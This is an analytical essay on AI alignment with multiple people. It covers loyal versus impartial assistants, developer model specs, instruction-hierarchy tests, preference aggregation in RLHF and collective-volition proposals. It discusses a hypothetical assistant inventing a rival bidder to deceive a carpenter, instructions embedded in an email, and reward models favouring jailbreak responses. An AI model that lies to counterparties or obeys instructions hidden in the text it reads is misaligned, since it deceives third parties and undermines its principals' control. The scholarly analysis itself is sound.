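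Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an impartially benevolent AI is also politically infeasible. Any developer with a realistic chance of building one would have incentives not to. Even companies with a public mission have to raise capital and obey their home governments. A single system built to serve all of humanity would also concentrate enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it would more likely impose its creators' values than achieve the best outcome for everyone. This is a strong argument against one machine that plans for the whole world, but it has less force against an ordinary assistant that gives some weight to the person it is dealing with.

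But Omar could exploit even such an assistant. If it gave way whenever the other side stood to lose more, he would have a reason to claim a loss of £30 whatever the real figure was. Honest bargaining deals with this better. Omar knows what this Friday would cost him, so he can offer Alice £20 off if she will wait. He would then lose £20 instead of £30, and she would gain £20 instead of £10. A loyal assistant would accept, and the shelves would arrive next Friday, which is also the date an impartial assistant would have chosen.

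The invented rival prevents this, because Omar now believes he will lose the order if he suggests waiting. That is one reason to treat the two versions differently even though the sums are equal. But bargaining helps only the people who take part in it. If Omar's sawing at midnight keeps his neighbour awake, no offer between Alice and Omar will take the neighbour into account.

### Direct and social alignment

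Economists call the effect on the neighbour an externality. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, use this idea to distinguish two kinds of alignment that people often confuse. A system has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

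Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. Better engineering can help in the first case, but in the second Mark will probably not change anything unless other people pressure him or the law requires it.

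Korinek and Balwit define an externality as an effect a system has on people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated for it. Omar's £30 is not an externality in the honest version, because he agreed to the date. In the dishonest version, he agreed only because of a lie. Korinek and Balwit count manipulating consumers into buying on false pretexts as an externality, and tricking a supplier into an early delivery seems no different. They can therefore object to the lie without objecting to the bargain itself.

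It is less obvious that Korinek and Balwit should accept the bargain. Their theoretical benchmark, *ideal social alignment*, assumes that society can rank all the choices, for example by adding up everyone's utility. If utility is measured in pounds, this Friday's total is −20, so it fails the test even if the assistant asked politely. But they regard the benchmark as unattainable, because people disagree too much to produce a complete ranking. In practice, they ask a system to respect only the rankings that society generally agrees on. For example, nearly everyone may agree that A is better than B and C without agreeing on whether B is better than C.

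People who don't agree on a ranking may still agree to leave one another free. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations whose AI systems compete for the same customers. Each corporation imposes large costs on the other, but society permits this as long as consumers benefit and both firms obey the law. Similar reasoning can justify Alice's assistant in asking for this Friday.

This standard is attractive because it requires no more of the assistant than most people already expect of Alice. Its weakness is that people lack agreement where they most need guidance. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a company's system may serve everyone in the company and still be misaligned with the country. Agreement can also lag behind technology. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments reserved it for important targets, and there was little need for a law against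 mass surveillance. Automation reduced the labour and created that need before the rules existed. And a majority can agree on something unjust, which the standard alone would not correct.

Korinek and Balwit also consider whether the rules should apply to Alice or to her assistant. Laws against fraud already apply to her. If she obeys them and the assistant does what she wants, it will not defraud anyone. But Alice may be dishonest, or she may be honest and her assistant may come up with the lie by itself while trying to get the early date she asked for. A rule that applies directly to the assistant covers both cases, and Korinek and Balwit argue that such rules are becoming more important as systems make more decisions. Such rules may also be easier to enforce, because it is easier to test a lending algorithm for bias than to find out whether individual loan officers are biased.

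### Norms that go with a role

The loyal machine and the impartial machine both aim to satisfy preferences, either one person's or everybody's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this aim. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. Suppose Alice wants the shelves this Friday because her mother is visiting. If her mother postpones the visit, an assistant that has learned only "Alice prefers this Friday" will keep pressing Omar for no reason.

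They also doubt that a single score can represent what a person cares about. A score works well enough for groceries, where most people are willing to trade quality against cost. But someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no ranking of the two, and scoring them would impose one. Preferences also change over time, as with Alice's alarm and coffee in the previous section, and people form them partly in response to what others want and expect.

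Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each system with the norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant and describe what this might involve:

- It does not presume to be certain of what the person wants, or assume that a preference in one situation holds in another.
- When a choice is hard because the options seem incomparable, it helps the person to understand them and leaves the decision to them.
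- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people. It might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse a request to harm others directly.

An assistant in this role would ask Omar for this Friday, because its job is to promote Alice's interests, but it would not invent a rival. If Alice and Omar had instead jointly engaged the machine as a mediator, pressing for this Friday would be wrong even without a lie, and the machine should point out that waiting is better for the two of them together. Whether the machine should be partial therefore depends on its role, a distinction it could not make if it were designed always to be loyal or always to be impartial.

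The proposal is closer to existing practice than it sounds. Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they rate higher. Developers usually describe this as learning human preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters typically judge which response is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, rather than which one they would like themselves. An annotator who loves swearing may still mark it down in a reply to a customer. Developers are in effect already training models to meet the standards of a role, though this doesn't guarantee that the models learn them.

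Roles can come with dubious customs, however. Many human negotiators say "that's my final offer" when it isn't. It's unclear from the idea of a good assistant whether Alice's assistant should do the same, so somebody has to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. If the stakeholders can't agree, the system could follow norms that they would hypothetically have agreed on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that disagreement does little damage when a system hardly affects outsiders, and that people will find it easier to agree on some norms than on a scale for ranking every outcome.

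This argument is convincing for the rule against inventing rivals, because Alice and Omar could each be on either side of the next deal and both can see that lies prevent better bargains. It is less convincing where the parties are unequal. The companies that build and sell assistants will certainly help negotiate the norms, but a carpenter who deals with other people's assistants may well not. A hypothetical agreement doesn't solve this, because someone still has to work out what Omar would have said.

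### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have each published an account of how they want their models to behave. Both accounts are closer to the norms of a role than to either loyalty to the user or impartiality between people.

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. From the top, the levels are:

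1. **Root:** fixed rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation. Most are prohibitions.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for example with the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from a business or programmer that builds a product on the model.
4. **User:** requests from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline:** defaults, such as not swearing, that context alone can override. Asking for a realistic pirate is enough.

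If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. So if Omar emails Alice's assistant and tells it to accept his price, the assistant should treat the email as information about Omar, not as an order.

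The present order dates from September 2025, when OpenAI placed root rules above system rules, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes on later updates, the most recent from August 2026, mention no change to the order. The September update also told assistants to act within a scope agreed with the user, as a consultant does for a client, and to minimise irreversible side effects.

OpenAI ranks developers above users, even though the user is the one talking to the machine. It lets developers restrict users because it trusts that those who do so too tightly will lose business in an open market. But it also acknowledges that developers and users may have different goals, and that users may not know what a developer has told the model. Competition therefore does little to protect users from restrictions they can't see.

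Developers cannot remove the protections that the root and system rules give users. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and letting them find out the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it.

People who are neither users nor developers get their main protection from the root rules, which forbid a model to contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Beyond those rules, OpenAI does not want its models to weigh everyone's interests on their own. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging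 morality on a very broad scale. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts demanding an ethical justification first as a violation.

By this standard, the assistant can certainly ask Omar for this Friday. It may not invent a rival if that amounts to fraud, and OpenAI's commitment not to let its models be used for targeted manipulation might also prohibit it. Truthfulness alone is a weaker safeguard, because OpenAI makes it a user-level default, which an explicit instruction can override.

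In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the order is not strict. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Whatever an operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

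Anthropic also says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and should basically never lie to anyone it deals with. Claude could ask Omar for this Friday on Alice's behalf, but it should not make up a rival, even if she told it to. This protects Omar more firmly than OpenAI's rule, because he doesn't have to show that the lie was illegal or manipulative. Neither company would have the assistant give up Alice's £10 just because Omar stands to lose more.

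### How consistently models keep to the ranking

Models don't always follow a published ranking. OpenAI says that its own models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or miss rare situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of scenarios. It reports that newer models generally comply better than older ones, and attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by more recent policies. OpenAI was testing its own models against its own rules. Because there are so few scenarios for each rule, the tests are more useful for showing a trend than for estimating how often a model will fail in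 everyday use.

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested how models handle conflicts between instructions at different levels. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3,538 examples across nine tasks. The instructions at different levels agreed in some examples and conflicted in others, where the model had to follow the higher-level one. All the models did much worse when there was a conflict, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that six models were unreliable even when the conflict was only about formatting. The models tended to favour certain kinds of instruction regardless of who had given them, which suggests that they were often not applying a ranking.

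Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these rates are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. The tests also measure only whether a model obeys the right person. If Alice tells her assistant to invent a rival carpenter and nobody above her has forbidden it, a test of instruction conflicts will count lying to Omar as a success, because the assistant followed the ranking.

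## Can the preferences of many people be combined into one goal?

A chain of command settles disputes between principals of different rank, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob, a couple who jointly own a household robot and want different things from it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gives a harder case in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). His robot serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it can't always please all five. If nobody in the house can overrule the others, the robot needs a rule that turns their preferences into one ranking.

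### Names before sums

Aggregation goes wrong if the robot works with preferences as people word them. Suppose one slice of cake remains, and Alice and Bob each want "that I get the slice". A robot that compared only the wording would conclude that they agree. Before combining the preferences, it has to rewrite them as "that Alice get the slice" and "that Bob get the slice", which shows that only one of them can have what they want. In the earlier notation, this means replacing u(w, i, t) with u(w, Alice, t) and u(w, Bob, t).

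Times need the same treatment. If Alice asks at six in the morning for quiet "now" and Bob asks at noon for music "now", the two wishes don't conflict.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Once the names are in place, the robot could simply add up everyone's scores. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this in 1955. He considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and made these assumptions:

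1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Someone who satisfies them chooses as if to get the highest expected value of some utility function.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

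It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Strong Pareto, a stronger version of the third assumption, adds that the group prefers one lottery to another if at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the other. With this assumption, the weights can all be positive.

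Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024), but later writers found several sound proofs. The idea is easiest to see with two people and four options, each scored by how good it is for each person.

| Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

Consider a lottery with a 0.4 chance of X, a 0.5 chance of Z and a 0.1 chance of N. Alice's expected score is 4 and Bob's is 5, exactly what they would get from Y. Both are therefore indifferent between Y and the lottery, and by Pareto indifference the group must be as well. Because the group also satisfies the axioms, its score for Y has to equal its expected score for the lottery:

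U(Y) = 0.4 U(X) + 0.5 U(Z) + 0.1 U(N)

We can set U(N) to zero and define Alice's weight, w_A, as a tenth of U(X) and Bob's weight, w_B, as a tenth of U(Z). Then U(Y) = 4w_A + 5w_B, which is a weighted sum of their scores. The same method works for any other option and for larger groups.

Pareto indifference has a consequence that many people would reject. Imagine that one coin toss decides between X and Z, and another decides between N and an option that gives both people 10. Alice and Bob each expect 5 from either toss, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between the tosses. But the first toss always leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing, while the second always gives them equal amounts. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake will prefer the second toss and so reject Pareto indifference. However, *On the stability of utilitarian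 aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group only nearly respects unanimous preferences, its ranking will still be close to one produced by a weighted sum.

### How much does each person count?

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Z and N are not available, so the robot has to choose between X and Y. If Alice and Bob count equally, X wins 10 to 9. If Bob's weight is more than 1.2 times Alice's, Y wins.

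Giving everyone equal weight doesn't solve this, because the units are arbitrary. Bob's scores of 0, 5 and 10 describe his preferences no better than 0, 10 and 20 would. With the larger numbers, Y scores 14 and beats X. Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone decides how a unit for Alice compares with a unit for Bob. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were meaningful, and anyone who adds people's utilities has to assume the same, at least in practice.

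Arrow studied what a group can do without such comparisons, when it knows only how each member ranks the options. He proved that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group (the Pareto principle).
- No single member is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.
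- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Majority voting shows the difficulty, because it can turn consistent individual rankings into a circular group ranking. Suppose Alice ranks beach, mountains, city; Bob ranks mountains, city, beach; and Carol ranks city, beach, mountains. Two of the three prefer the beach to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the beach.

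Adding utilities avoids the circle because it uses information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's conditions rule out. But Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow's impossibility survives when everyone satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so knowing each person's attitudes to lotteries is not enough. Bob's attitudes to lotteries show that he finds the gap between one pair of options twice as large as the gap between another pair, but not how either gap compares with Alice's. Comparing them requires an outside judgment or information about other options, and independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out using other options.

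Peitler and Schlag argue against that condition with an example from David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because they get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth prefers y because he or she has a fatal illness that is cured only under y. If the group considers only these two options, x looks better because more children prefer it. If the group also considers imaginary options in which one of the four dies, it can see that an extra toy is a tiny gain by comparison.

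They propose rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then adding them. They prove that this rule follows from conditions close to Arrow's if the result may depend on either people's preferences over unavailable options or the set of available options. The choice between these two can change the result. If X and Y are the only options the robot considers, each scores 1 for one person and 0 for the other, so they tie. If Z and N also set the scale, X wins by 1 to 0.9.

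In another example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Measured in dollars, the single price is better for consumers, with a total benefit of $82,500 against $71,250. On the rescaled measure, the single price lowers each student's score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises each adult's from 0.25 to only about 0.33, so separate prices are better if there are as many students as adults. The results differ because the dollar measure counts every dollar equally, while the rescaled measure gives less weight to each dollar that goes to adults. It does so because the most that adults could gain as a group is about six times the most that students could.

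Rescaling this way gives someone who barely cares which option wins the same range of scores as someone whose life depends on it. Other methods of rescaling can be much worse. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an AI that gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. He imagines a man who wants one outcome and finds all others equally worthless. Because nearly all his scores are the same, the AI has to stretch them enormously to reach that variance. With 10^24 possible outcomes, his favourite would end up about 10^12 above the rest. The gap between best and worst would be only about 3.5 for someone whose scores are spread evenly, so this one man would outvote eight billion people, whatever he wanted.

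### Preferences about other people

If the robot still has to choose between X and Y, it would choose X, which has a total score of 10 in the table against 9 for Y. But these scores measure only how good each option is for Alice and Bob themselves, and people also care about one another. Suppose Alice values Bob's welfare half as much as her own. Her score for X is still 10, since Bob gets nothing from it, but her score for Y rises from 4 to 6.5. This raises the total for Y to 11.5, so the robot would now choose Y.

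Alice still prefers X, by 10 to 6.5, but she loses it because she cares about Bob. If Bob cared about her to the same degree, the totals would be 15 for X and 13.5 for the alternative, so X would win again. A robot that adds such scores will therefore favour people who care only about themselves at the expense of those who care about them.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this double counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire swimmers. Each swimmer then benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin argued that this is incompatible with counting everyone equally.

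Malice makes the problem worse. Suppose that Bob has 20 neighbours, and that each of them subtracts a tenth of his welfare from their own score. Every unit that Bob gains then lowers the neighbours' combined score by two units, so the robot should try to make him worse off, even if no neighbour hates him much. Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on envy, resentment, sadism and malice. He held that people who bear ill will towards others still belong to the moral community, except for the hostile part of their personality. He later excluded benevolent preferences about others too.

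Excluding all preferences about other people can go badly wrong in a family. Suppose Bob is Alice's son, and she values his welfare twice as much as her own. She now scores Y at 14 and X at 10, so she and Bob both prefer Y. A robot that counted only their own welfare would still choose X, by 10 to 9. This violates the Pareto principle, the least controversial of Harsanyi's and Arrow's conditions. The robot could defer to unanimous preferences and ignore preferences about others only when people disagree, but it would then no longer be maximising a single sum. Dworkin's exclusion is easier to defend for a machine that serves a whole town, where unanimity is rare and grudges are common.

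### Pooled ratings work like a vote

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of many people, often without choosing a rule for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the raters' comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. The usual method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response a to response b is

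P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r is the score. It looks for the scores that make the observed answers most likely. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree, this procedure ranks responses by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. With three candidates, a voter's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0.

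Suppose 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. A majority of 60 prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. But the Borda scores are

- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

so B wins. Dividing these totals by 200 gives each candidate's average rate of victory against the other two, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores put the responses in Borda order. At the best fit, a small change in any score makes no difference to the likelihood of the data, which is possible only if the model predicts the right average win rate for every response. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score also ranks them by their actual average win rate, which is the Borda order. In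 the example, the fitted model matches these averages but still mispredicts the individual contests. It predicts that about 58% of voters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response, so real reward models follow the Borda order only approximately. Borda count may be a reasonable rule, because it favours responses that most people find acceptable, and B is nobody's last choice. But developers may believe they are measuring which response is best on average when they are actually counting people's rankings as votes.

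Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. The raters' preferences are indexical because each rater judges what is useful to them, but the developer pools the ratings without recording who each rater is. The reward model could have learned that the grant matters to poorer students if the data had shown which users were poor. Raters may also differ from the public, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't represent society's preferences.

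Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If A's 60 supporters falsely rank C second and B last, B drops to 80 points, C rises to 100, and A wins with 120.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a public dataset in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each set of judgments and on both together. They checked how often each model gave the higher score to a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

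| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, and judged responses by the bottom of the range. A response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other has a wide range, so this method gives it a lower score. Predicting a range was no improvement by itself, because the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when they judged responses by the average of the range.

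This is good evidence that pooling ratings hides disagreement and that a model can recover some of it without data on who gave which rating. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than from groups of people with different interests, and the researchers tested reward models, not finished chatbots. Caution also wouldn't solve the college adviser's problem. Information about the Pell Grant is very useful to some students and irrelevant to others, so a cautious model would probably leave it out too.

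### Other ways to count the ratings

More recent work has found that the result can depend on seemingly technical details. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to one that counts how many contests each response wins. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, A wins both of its contests, so this step changes the winner from B to A.

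Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, but adding C makes B win the Borda count because everyone prefers B to C. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so how often a response appears in the training data can affect its score. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though a designer still has to decide what counts as close.

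A reward model can even contradict a unanimous vote. Real models compute scores from features that many responses share, so they can't adjust one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that, for a wide class of training methods, the model can score one response higher even when every rater prefers the other. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for simple reward models. On both artificial and real data, the algorithm violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method.

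*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids scores altogether. It trains a model so that raters would prefer its responses to those of any rival at least half the time. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three holidays, the model mixes its answers instead of settling on one. This method does better than Borda count in the worst case. Let η measure how reliably raters pick the response they value more. When η is large, raters nearly always choose their favourite whether they care a lot or a little, so comparisons contain little information about strength of feeling. The best possible policy may then be at least about η times as good for the raters, on average, as the one that Borda count selects. For Nash learning this factor is at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller factor.

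Nash learning would still not help the low-income students, since a majority prefers to hear nothing about the grant. To help them, developers need to know how much people care. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater reveal enough about the different types of rater to pursue almost any measure of social welfare. With only one comparison from each rater, developers cannot tell an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one.

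Developers can also avoid combining preferences by training separate reward models for different groups, or by adapting one model to each user. This suits advice that affects only the person who asks for it, but Alice and Bob's robot would still have to choose between their preferences when deciding who gets the cake.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of a lottery. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what happens if they don't. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They know they disagree, and neither expects to persuade the other.

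If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, if it looks red, and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it will look green, so he expects 27 too. Both therefore prefer this bet to splitting the cake. Critch proved that a robot cannot carry out the bet if it gives their expected utilities weights that never change, and that whatever those weights are, at least one of them would expect to do worse than under the bet.

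He called a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, each judging by their own beliefs. In general, a Pareto optimal machine must evaluate each person's utility using that person's beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting the cake scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. When the principals have the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

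An uncomfortable consequence is that the machine will gradually stop serving people whose predictions fail. After three independent observations like the red cake, it would give Alice's preferences 729 times as much weight as Bob's, and Bob agreed to this only because he expected his own predictions to be right.

Whether he should be held to it depends on how much authority an agreement has when the people making it hold contradictory beliefs. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the sensors. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever the robot sees, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each of them only 15 on average. Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when beliefs differ, a group generally can't both respect unanimous preferences and have a consistent set of probabilities and utilities of its own. Critch keeps the requirement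 to respect unanimous preferences, but Peitler and Schlag cite several economists who weaken it, which would let the robot decline the bet.

Critch's result also leaves people to bargain over how much the machine should serve each of them. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, since any change would make her worse off. Critch lists this bargaining problem as unsolved, along with the incentive to misreport one's beliefs or to exaggerate how well one could do without an agreement.

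### Would people agree if they thought longer?

Perhaps preferences conflict mainly because people are ignorant, hasty or confused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these idealised wishes agree.

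Reflection would remove some conflicts. If Alice and Bob quarrel about which medicine will cure their child, more knowledge may settle it. But if each of them needs the only dose of a drug, they can know everything about it, think clearly, and both still want "that I get the dose", where "I" means a different person for each. Similarly, Lewis's two gods knew every fact about their world but still had different positions in it.

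Alice and Bob might agree on reflection that a coin toss should decide, which would give them a common goal about the procedure. Each would still hope to win unless reflection also made them impartial. The proposal needs a separate argument that reflection has this effect, because a person who reflects carefully may well conclude that her own life, or her child's, matters more to her than a stranger's.

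People's views about what is good for everyone may not converge either. One reader of Miller's essay replied that some improvements would please almost everyone, such as curing somebody who is dying of cancer. Miller answered that even research into extending life is controversial, because many people think mortality is natural and good. The reader is right that a machine could do a lot of good without resolving every disagreement, but Miller's example shows that people may agree on less than it seems from inside one culture.

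The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single answer even for one person. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), he points out that there are many ways to idealise somebody, and the result may depend on which arguments she hears first, how far her intelligence is increased and whom she talks to. Alice could ask which process her idealised self would choose, but she would already need a process to find that out. At some point she has to decide, because she can't discover the answer by examining what she already wants. Yudkowsky warns that an AI whose values differ slightly from ours could produce a world that we would consider worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why small differences in values between one reflective human and another should be any safer.

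His doubts mean that whoever chooses the process of reflection also influences the result. For a group, somebody also has to choose a rule for combining their preferences. The doubts don't show that reflection is useless, and few people would want a machine to act on their mistakes.

### Cederborg's objection to serving a group

Cederborg argues that every such rule is dangerous if a sufficiently powerful AI follows it. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like to see the other 49% suffer. An AI that always chooses the option a majority prefers to every alternative will make the 49% suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, constitutions would restrain the majority, and a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

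A later version of Yudkowsky's proposal tries to protect minorities with a lottery. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate on the assumption that if they fail to agree, one of them, drawn at random, will decide everything. This forces the majority to compromise. Cederborg replies that it also gives a delegate more bargaining power the more harm he wishes to do. Suppose one of 100 delegates represents Bill, who wants everyone else to suffer. If Bill's plan would leave each of the others 1,000 units worse off, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 10 units each, and they should be willing to concede almost that much to avoid it. If his plan would leave them only 10 units worse off, they would concede no more than 0.1.

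Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off would stop Bill, but in a population of billions, somebody will object to anything the AI does, including doing nothing. Cederborg concludes that the problem is the aim of doing what a group wants, because it gives individuals no real say over the preferences the AI adopts about them. His simplest example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else wants Dave to stop being that sort of person, and none of them objects to altering his mind. An AI that does what the group wants will alter him, but one that gives each person a say over the preferences it adopts about them will leave him alone, so Cederborg argues that no AI can do both.

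Dworkin's distinction offers a partial answer. The others' wish to change Dave, the majority's malice and Bill's malice are all preferences about somebody else. If the AI counts only what people want for themselves, it will leave Dave alone. It would still be combining the preferences of everyone in the group. Cederborg could reply that it is no longer doing what the group wants, but this is a dispute about what to call it.

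The answer is only partial because personal preferences can also justify harming Dave. If his housemates can hear the cracking, they want quiet for themselves, and with enough housemates, their preferences could outweigh his in any sum. Protecting him then requires a rule that limits what the AI may do to a person however the preferences add up, such as a right not to have one's mind altered without consent.

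The urgency of the objection depends on the kind of AI. Cederborg assumes an AI that nobody can resist and that has no restrictions on how it treats individuals. Alice and Bob's robot is subject to the law and has an off switch, and Bob can leave if it treats him badly enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose separate systems with role-specific norms, which would be closer to that case than a single AI serving all of humanity would be.

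## How do separate goals become a common goal?

A rule for combining people's preferences can give a robot a single ranking to act on, but those people may still want what they wanted before. People also reach common goals without such a rule, by dealing with one another. Common goals are easy to misidentify because people with separate goals can coordinate their actions as well as people who share one.

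Suppose Ana and Ben each like to have the swimming pool to themselves. She swims in the morning because she expects him in the evening, and he swims in the evening because he expects her in the morning. They coordinate their behaviour but have no common goal, since neither cares whether the other has to share the pool.

Now suppose they buy a car together because neither can afford one alone. Both want the car to run, but this common goal is only instrumental, since Ana needs the car to get to her job and Ben needs it to get to his. If Ana starts working from home, she may stop caring whether it runs.

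If Ana and someone else both want a sick friend to recover, for the friend's sake, they share an end. Ana would want this even if she had everything else she wanted.

### Cooperation under threat

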